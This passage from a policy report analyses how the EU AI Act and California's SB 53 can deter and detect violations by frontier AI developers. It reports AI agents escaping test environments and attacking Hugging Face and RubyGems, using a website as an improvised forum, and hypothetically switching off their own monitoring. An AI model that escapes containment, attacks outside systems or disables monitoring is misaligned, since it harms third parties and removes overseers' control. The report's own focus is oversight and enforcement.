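OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act did not apply to these incidents, because it generally exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers in the Euronews report argued that this exemption put the escapes outside the AI Office's authority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article that also described the Hugging Face case as a murky area for enforcement.

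If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could not supervise a model until its developer released it, even though an agent can attack someone else's computers months earlier. A developer could reduce its legal risk by testing for longer and releasing later. This would usually be good for safety, but not if the tests themselves were dangerous.

Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* reports that Virkkunen maintains existing legislation can deal with such systems. The Act partly supports her, since it requires providers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks that stem from developing a model as well as from selling and using it. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could reply that it never intended to test its agents on real companies, and that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world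 one.

Whether the exemption for testing before release protects OpenAI may depend on which models escaped. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in Europe, it would be harder to call the exercise pre-release testing. The company might answer that the tested version lacked the usual safeguards and was therefore a different product. The exemption would be a stronger defence for a model that no customer had used.

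OpenAI notified the AI Office of the attack on Hugging Face, perhaps because it thought it had a duty to report. It may instead have reported as a precaution, since the attack was already public or about to be. In either case, the company could still dispute the Commission's view if it had to defend itself against a fine.

### Incidents that Brussels learned about from others

A supervisor that relies on companies' reports needs them to report bad news. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to Yicai. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint is consistent with OpenAI having notified the office, if it did so after publishing the post.

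OpenAI filed no report on two other incidents. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm an attempted attack. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about the episode. OpenAI also had not reported that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

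OpenAI may not have broken the law. Providers must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be to qualify. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since the company reported its worst known incident but not milder ones. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch is also a member of the Commission's scientific panel, so at least one of the AI Office's own advisers sees this uncertainty.

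California and the EU share another weakness. A comparison of their reporting rules found that neither provides a way to combine related incidents that are too small to report individually, or requires developers to report near misses. An agent that misuses a website in spring and probes a software registry in May might trigger no report, although the two events together suggest that the test environment does not fully contain the agent. If the office had known about both events, it could have asked OpenAI about the test environment before July.

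The AI Office has opened three channels through which it can learn of violations without depending on developers. Anyone can complain about a suspected violation within the office's jurisdiction. Companies that build products on a model can complain if they believe its provider has given them poor documentation or neglected security. People who work with a provider can report violations confidentially.

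The RubyGems researchers could have used the complaint channel, and an engineer who knew of an unreported escape could use the whistleblower channel. Both channels make detection more likely without an inspection, but officials still have to investigate the reports they receive. An anonymous message that a test environment is insecure would help little if nobody at the office had time to request the environment's records.

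### The size of the AI Office

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan. Agence Europe similarly reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The team is small relative to the industry, but few companies develop frontier models. If a dozen companies offer models with systemic risks, the unit has three people for each.

Three people could read a company's framework, question its staff and check whether a required test took place before a release. They probably could not keep up if they tried to repeat the tests on every new model. The New York Times article also found that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needed. The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and it can call on its scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Miles Brundage,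 the first author of the proposal for frontier AI audits, as a member. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself.

A government that tests models risks the same accidents that developers do. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. If the AI Office starts running its own evaluations, it will need staff who can contain agents as well as staff who can judge their abilities.

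Three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding rules depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to develop the ability to verify developers' claims, such as how much computing power they used and what their evaluations found. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

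Some of the hesitation is political. Axel Voss, a German conservative and ally of the Commission's president, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. The New York Times article reported that European leaders feared the economic and geopolitical costs of stricter regulation if other countries did not follow. Developers can see this hesitation too. If they think the Commission has a 50% chance of proving a violation, but only a 10% chance of then being willing to fine a large American company, they would put the chance of a fine at 5%. Doubling the size of the evaluation unit would not change the Commission's 10% chance of being willing to impose the fine.

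### Supervision beyond the EU

Italy had leverage over OpenAI in 2023 partly because other countries might have copied its restriction. Few countries outside the EU could follow the AI Office in the same way. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were legally binding.

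Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions requires a model's developer to evaluate it. Many have created bodies that can study models, but almost none of these bodies has the power to act on its findings. Such a body can still make enforcement possible in the EU by sharing its results with the AI Office. On its own, it can raise the chance of detecting a dangerous model, but a developer that ignores its findings faces no penalty.

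Prohibitions have a similar gap, in that they cover what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Authorities therefore usually have to wait for harm before they can enforce them. The mapping is a working paper that records the rules as they stood on 30 July 2026. It counts provisions, not how well they are enforced, so a country with fewer laws could still supervise developers better.

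Researchers disagree about how much European rules change what developers do elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that AI companies can comply with EU law mainly by producing extra documents for Europe, while selling the same model everywhere. Privacy law, by contrast, often required companies to rebuild their data systems, after which they had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. The opposing argument is that the code of practice requires safety measures for the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

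Each argument can be right about different duties. A developer can easily publish a training-data summary for Europe alone. But it usually tests a model once, before selling it in many countries, so a European requirement to secure the test environment would also protect companies outside Europe from an agent that escapes during testing.

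## What speed, hidden harm and competition do to deterrence

If the European Commission fines a developer under the AI Act, the developer will probably be selling newer models by then. Three conditions distinguish AI development from the industries where researchers have measured deterrence: speed, harm that outsiders cannot easily see, and competition that puts developers who delay at a disadvantage. The table compares the cases on the points these conditions affect.

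| Case | How visible the violations were | Time to the sanction | Cost of the sanction | Evidence that other firms changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA press releases | Inspectors had to find them | Same time as the penalty | At least $40,000, plus bad publicity | Strong: about 30% fewer violations within 50 km |
| Fines on American paper mills | Mills reported them every month | Over five months on average | $48,000 on average | Strong: about two-thirds fewer violations for a year |
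| Random OSHA inspections | Inspectors had to find them | Not measured | Usually a small fine | None found at other companies |
| Closure orders in Gujarat | Inspectors had to measure discharges | Four months in one case | Lost production | Not measured |
| FTC letters about Covid cures | Anyone could read the claims | 48 hours to answer a letter | Removing the claim; lawsuits were rare | Unknown |
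| FTC orders against Everalbum and Rite Aid | Hidden until journalists reported them | 20 months to over three years | Deletion of models the companies no longer used | Not measured |
| European fines on Clearview | Hidden until journalists reported them | 18 months in the Dutch case | About €100 million, all unpaid in April 2025 | Little: similar services kept operating |
| Italy's restriction of ChatGPT | Users saw the data leak | Ten days | About a month without Italian users | Little: Character.AI later had similar faults |
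| Italy's fine on OpenAI | Users saw the data leak | 19 months | €15 million, until a court annulled it | None known |
| National blocks on Grok | Anyone could see the images | About two weeks | Up to three weeks without a market | Unclear: most rivals already blocked such images |
| Voluntary commitments | Missing documents were obvious, but practices were hidden | No sanction | Reputation only | Some companies copied Anthropic's framework |
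| California's SB 53 | Outsiders could check some documents | No known penalty in 11 months | Up to $1 million per violation | None known |
| California's suit against OpenAI | The victim noticed the attack | Under four months to the lawsuit | Undecided | None known by early December |
| EU supervision of AI models | Officials can demand records | No sanction in four months | Up to 3% of turnover | Too early to tell |

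Only the press releases and the paper-mill fines have strong evidence of general deterrence. In both cases, the regulator already had a regular source of information about violations. But these are also among the few cases researchers have studied with a good comparison group, so the weak evidence in the AI rows may partly reflect a lack of research.

### Cases that outlast models

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, an average of at least one model every three and a half months. At that pace, a developer would release one more model in the time California took to sue OpenAI, and two or three during the nine months in which Ofcom reached no finding on Grok. It would release five or six during a case as long as those that led to the Dutch fine on Clearview, Italy's fine on OpenAI or the Everalbum order, and more than ten during one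 as long as Rite Aid's. Only Italy's restriction of ChatGPT and the blocks on Grok took much less time than the gap between two releases. *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation*, from techieray, a regular survey of AI regulation, likewise includes "Bans move faster than fines".

A slow case can still deter misconduct that continues from model to model. A developer that skips the same test before every release is still breaking the rule when the first model is obsolete, and a fine can change what it does next. Delay does more damage to remedies that apply to one model, such as an order to delete it. Delay also leaves competitors unsure what the law requires. If twelve developers each release a model every three and a half months, they will release about 60 before an 18-month case ends and they learn whether the conduct was illegal.

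Speed also lets a company respond to a sanction by changing the product slightly and continuing the harm. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this as a game between a regulator and a firm. The regulator first commits to a way of detecting harmful conduct. If it catches and sanctions the firm, the firm can stop or pay to redesign the product. The redesigned version is a new violation that the regulator has to detect. When the law limits the size of the sanction, the game has three possible outcomes: the firm complies from the start, causes harm but stops once the regulator recognises the violation, or keeps redesigning.

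A simplified example shows how deterrence depends on the speed of detection. A harmful feature earns a developer $10 million a month, each sanction costs $20 million and each redesign costs $10 million. If the regulator takes a year to detect each version, a redesign earns $120 million and costs $30 million, including the next sanction, so the developer keeps redesigning. If the regulator doubles its monitoring and detects each version in six months, a redesign still earns $60 million, so the developer continues. The regulator then has two cases a year instead of one, but the public suffers as much harm as before. The developer stops after its first sanction only if detection takes less than three months, and complies from the start only if detection takes less than two.

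Jin and colleagues call the stage before the threshold "congestion" because the extra monitoring creates work for the regulator without reducing harm. They also find that the threshold rises if the firm can use AI to redesign more cheaply. In the example, if a redesign costs $1 million instead of $10 million, the developer will stop only if the regulator detects each version in about two months instead of three.

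Regulators can use AI to monitor too, but people usually have to check what it flags. If a tool flags 200 product changes a month, of which 20 are real violations, and the staff can review 40, they find about four violations. A more precise tool that flags only 60 changes, including the same 20 violations, would let the same staff find about 13. Jin and colleagues conclude that a low rate of false alarms can matter as much as more intensive detection.

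The changes to Grok partly resemble this game. The restrictions reduced the number of images, but each left another way to make them, which journalists or regulators then had to find. Under SB 53, an even easier redesign is to rewrite a disputed sentence in a safety framework.

The model has only one firm, so it covers how a sanction affects that firm but not general deterrence. Still, it gives an agency with few staff a reason to watch one developer closely enough to pass the threshold before moving to the next, much as Kleiman and Kilmer recommended. If the agency spread the same staff over twelve developers, it might stay below the threshold with all of them.

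### Harm that is hard to trace

Suppose someone uses an AI agent to steal from a company's customers. A small firm built the agent on a frontier developer's model, rewrote its instructions and connected it to other software. To blame the theft on a test the developer skipped, an investigator must prove which model the agent used, that the model made a difference, that the test would have revealed the danger, and that the developer would have fixed it. If the investigator has a 50% chance of proving each point, the chance of proving all four is about 6%.

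The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) excludes harm that a model causes together with other software unless the model materially contributed. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. These exclusions are reasonable, because a developer should not have to answer for information anyone could find in a library, but they give the developer's lawyers two more points to dispute.

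Some dangerous conduct has no outside victim. If an agent switches off its monitoring during a test and an engineer notices an hour later, nobody outside the company has reason to complain. The next agent to do this might reach another company's systems. A regulator that waits for complaints would learn of the problem only then, long after the developer made the risky decision.

California's legislators made this problem worse when they narrowed SB 53. According to the California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* adds that, until harm occurs, a developer has no duty to report the details of a risk or to update its assessment when it discovers a new risk. A developer can therefore know about a serious danger for months without having to tell the state.

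*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Stanford and the University of British Columbia, treats this lack of information as a basic feature of the industry. The paper presents a computer simulation of developers, customers, investors and regulators. The simulated regulator cannot observe what a model can really do and acts on published test scores, incidents and press coverage. This is an assumption of the simulation, but it describes a regulator without inspection powers fairly well.

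### Ways to raise the chance of detection

Incident reports are the source of information that takes a regulator the least effort, because the developer does most of the work. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but under AGORA's text, the state's Office of Emergency Services "shall" review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public. A less prominent rule in the law could help investigators more. It requires a developer that removes information from a published safety document to describe what it removed and keep the original for five years, so an investigator with a subpoena can later compare the two versions.

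A developer's report can contain only what the developer has noticed and is willing to disclose, but employees can reveal what it is hiding. If 20 employees know that their company skipped a test, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance to 1%, that figure falls to 18%. Real figures could differ widely because colleagues influence one another, but protection from retaliation clearly matters.

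SB 53 broadened this protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can now safely tell the authorities if a large developer breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it. But the protection does not cover contractors, who often do safety work such as trying to make a model misbehave, or staff at outside firms that evaluate models. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which is 0.002% of the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee may be a greater threat to the company.

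The Institute for Law & AI also doubts that the state would always act on a report. If an employee reports a catastrophic danger but the company has broken no law, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene. The employee therefore risks their career to report information that officials may be unable to use.

Audits can uncover a skipped test even when nobody dares to report it, provided the auditor can read the records. But auditors may notice less over time. Jin and Lee found in *A Tale of Repetition* that inspectors visiting a Florida restaurant for the first time reported 27% more violations than inspectors who had been there before. The main explanations were that restaurants adapted to the habits of inspectors they knew, and that inspectors paid more attention on their first visit. A developer could similarly learn which records its auditor usually opens. Changing auditors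 regularly would help, but a new auditor may need months to understand a frontier developer.

Regulators can also offer lower penalties to companies that report their own violations. Landeo and Spier, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, study violations committed by groups and find that leniency works best when it depends on who reports first, which makes each member hurry to confess before the others. Such a rule could work where a developer and an outside testing firm had agreed to conceal a bad result. It would do less for a violation inside one company, unless the law also offered leniency to individual managers.

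In *Relational enforcement*, Achim and Knoepfle (2024) model a regulator that combines self-reporting with inspections. The regulator inspects at regular intervals as long as the firm says it is complying. If the firm admits a breach, the regulator stops inspecting and fines it until it complies again. Inspectors spend no time confirming what the firm has admitted, so an agency with a few specialists could use that time to examine another developer.

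*Dynamic Amnesty Programs* (Kapon, 2022) shows that a regulator may do best by offering steadily more generous leniency to offenders who report themselves, then withdrawing the offer and starting again. Offenders with little to gain from their crimes report at any time, while those with the most to gain wait for the best terms. The developer with the most profitable violation might therefore be the last to report it.

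None of these schemes can replace detection. If the chance of being caught is 5% and the fine is $50 million, staying silent costs a developer $2.5 million on average, so it will report itself only if the reduced penalty is lower than that. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, as under SB 53, the reduced penalty has to be below $50,000 at the same 5% chance. Confessing can also lead to private lawsuits and bad publicity, which the regulator cannot waive. California used OpenAI's own disclosures in its lawsuit, which gives other developers another reason to say nothing.

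### What a week's delay is worth

Competition increases what a developer gains by breaking a rule. Suppose a developer can gain $40 million by skipping a required test and releasing a model one week earlier. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million could not deter it, even if the state caught every violation. The state would have to prove more than 40 separate violations for the penalties to exceed the gain. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is $900 million for a developer with a turnover of $30 billion. A fine of that size deters the violation if the developer thinks its chance of being fined is above 4.4%.

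These figures are illustrative and depend on the revenue assumed. Fortune reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026, which would raise the maximum EU fine to $1.5 billion and lower the required chance to 2.7%.

But a week may be worth much more than $40 million. According to Fortune, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week, after growing by about 47% in one quarter. If delaying a model by a week delayed all of that growth by a week, the company would lose about $400 million in revenue over a quarter. This estimate is high, because customers have other reasons to buy and older models stay on sale. If turnover were $68 billion, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, and the chance of being fined would have to be about 20% to deter the company.

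The EU's cap also depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which helps a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue a year earlier was $1.4 billion a quarter, an annual rate of $5.6 billion. A 3% fine on that revenue would be about $170 million. The chance of a fine would have to exceed 24% to deter a violation worth $40 million, and no fine under the cap could deter one worth $400 million.

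*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation under India's data-protection law for a company that saves 100 million rupees a year by not protecting data properly, but risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of another billion. The company complies if the combined chance of a data breach, detection and a sanction is above 2.9%. The analysis concludes that India's fines are large enough and that the regulator's capacity to detect violations is what limits deterrence. This may also be true of the EU when little is at stake in a violation. In California, the penalty is too small to deter a developer in a hurry, however good the state's investigators are.

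### Disasters that no developer could pay for

Even an unlimited fine cannot take more than a company has. Suppose a precaution costing $100 million would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI disaster that would do $500 billion of damage. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $500 million of expected damage. But a developer with $60 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $60 million, and it won't take the precaution if it cares only about money. A start-up with $1 billion in assets has an expected loss of only $1 million.

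For dangers of this size, a regulator has to act on missing precautions before a disaster, while the company can still pay. A requirement to buy insurance could also help, because an insurer would charge more if it found weak safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments buy frontier developers' products only if the developers have explicit cover for AI risks. They also want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude such risks from their policies. But insurers also have limited assets, and no ordinary policy would cover $500 billion.

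Penalties for individuals could deter some managers even if the company would go bankrupt. Georgetown Law (2026) argues that American regulators usually pursue technology companies rather than individuals, which protects executives, major investors and managers. An executive who has already been paid for a fast release loses little when a later fine falls on the shareholders. At paper mills, by contrast, an employee who falsified a report could go to prison.

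### Rules for the wrong company

Frontier developers often sell access to their models to specialist companies, which adapt them for uses such as medicine or customer service. A regulator may find it easier to act against the specialists, because the public uses their products. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that holding specialists to a low safety standard can reduce safety. In the paper's model, a developer first chooses how safe to make its AI, a specialist can then make it safer, and the two share the revenue.

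In the simplest version of the model, where the developer and the specialist have equal costs and equal shares of revenue, the developer brings safety to 25 points and the specialist raises it to 50. A rule requiring the specialist's product to reach at least 40 would lower the final product's safety from 50 to 40. The developer would stop working on safety because it knows the specialist has to reach 40 by itself if necessary, and the specialist would do just enough to comply.

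Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer has to reach 50 points and the specialist 100, safety doubles and each company earns a third more than it did without rules. Each had invested too little because it paid the full cost of its own safety work but received only half of the additional revenue. Without a binding rule, neither could trust the other to do more.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds no such backfiring in a model with several competing specialists. A low standard has no effect because competition already leads the specialists to exceed it. A higher standard increases investment in safety, as do higher fines for accidents, although very strict rules could drive the developer out of the market. This market is more realistic than one with a single specialist, so backfiring may be less common than Laufer and colleagues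 suggest.

Both models assume that companies obey the standard, so they cannot show what happens when enforcement is rare. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. But in both models, a developer may invest too little in safety because other companies receive part of the benefit. This is a reason not to rely on cases against companies such as Rytr, which have products that are easy to examine but don't train the most capable models.

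### Why frontier developers may be easy to deter

One reason to think that an occasional case would influence frontier developers more than most firms is that there are so few of them. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI identified OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known developers above SB 53's computing threshold, and OpenAI as the only one that also had enough revenue to count as large. Others may have qualified without disclosing how much computing power they used. Fewer than half of the managers in the pollution survey recognised the case from their own industry, but a frontier developer would almost certainly hear about a lawsuit against OpenAI.

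These companies also get close attention from the press and groups such as the Midas Project. Any case against a leading AI company is international news, unlike most OSHA penalties.

Some employees of AI developers are also willing to speak out. The California Attorney General's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A developer that loses ten leading researchers after a scandal may fall behind by more than a week, and that delay could outweigh what it gained by skipping a test.

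Plans to sell shares to the public also put pressure on developers to be careful. If a company is worth $500 billion and a lawsuit reduces its value by 1%, its owners lose $5 billion, 5,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, a November 2026 report by The Next Web, describes one attempt by critics to apply pressure before a share sale. But a share sale can also make a developer less careful, because investors may pay more for a company that has just released the most capable model.

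OpenAI's decision to pause some work on Astra in August, before California sued, fits the view that frontier developers respond quickly to pressure, but the missing Seoul frameworks do not. Developers seem to respond more to embarrassment after a serious accident than after a broken promise.

Reporters, researchers and investors can also react only to what they discover. If a developer skips a test and the model causes no visible harm, no newspaper will report the skipped test, no researcher outside the project will resign over it, and the share price will not move.
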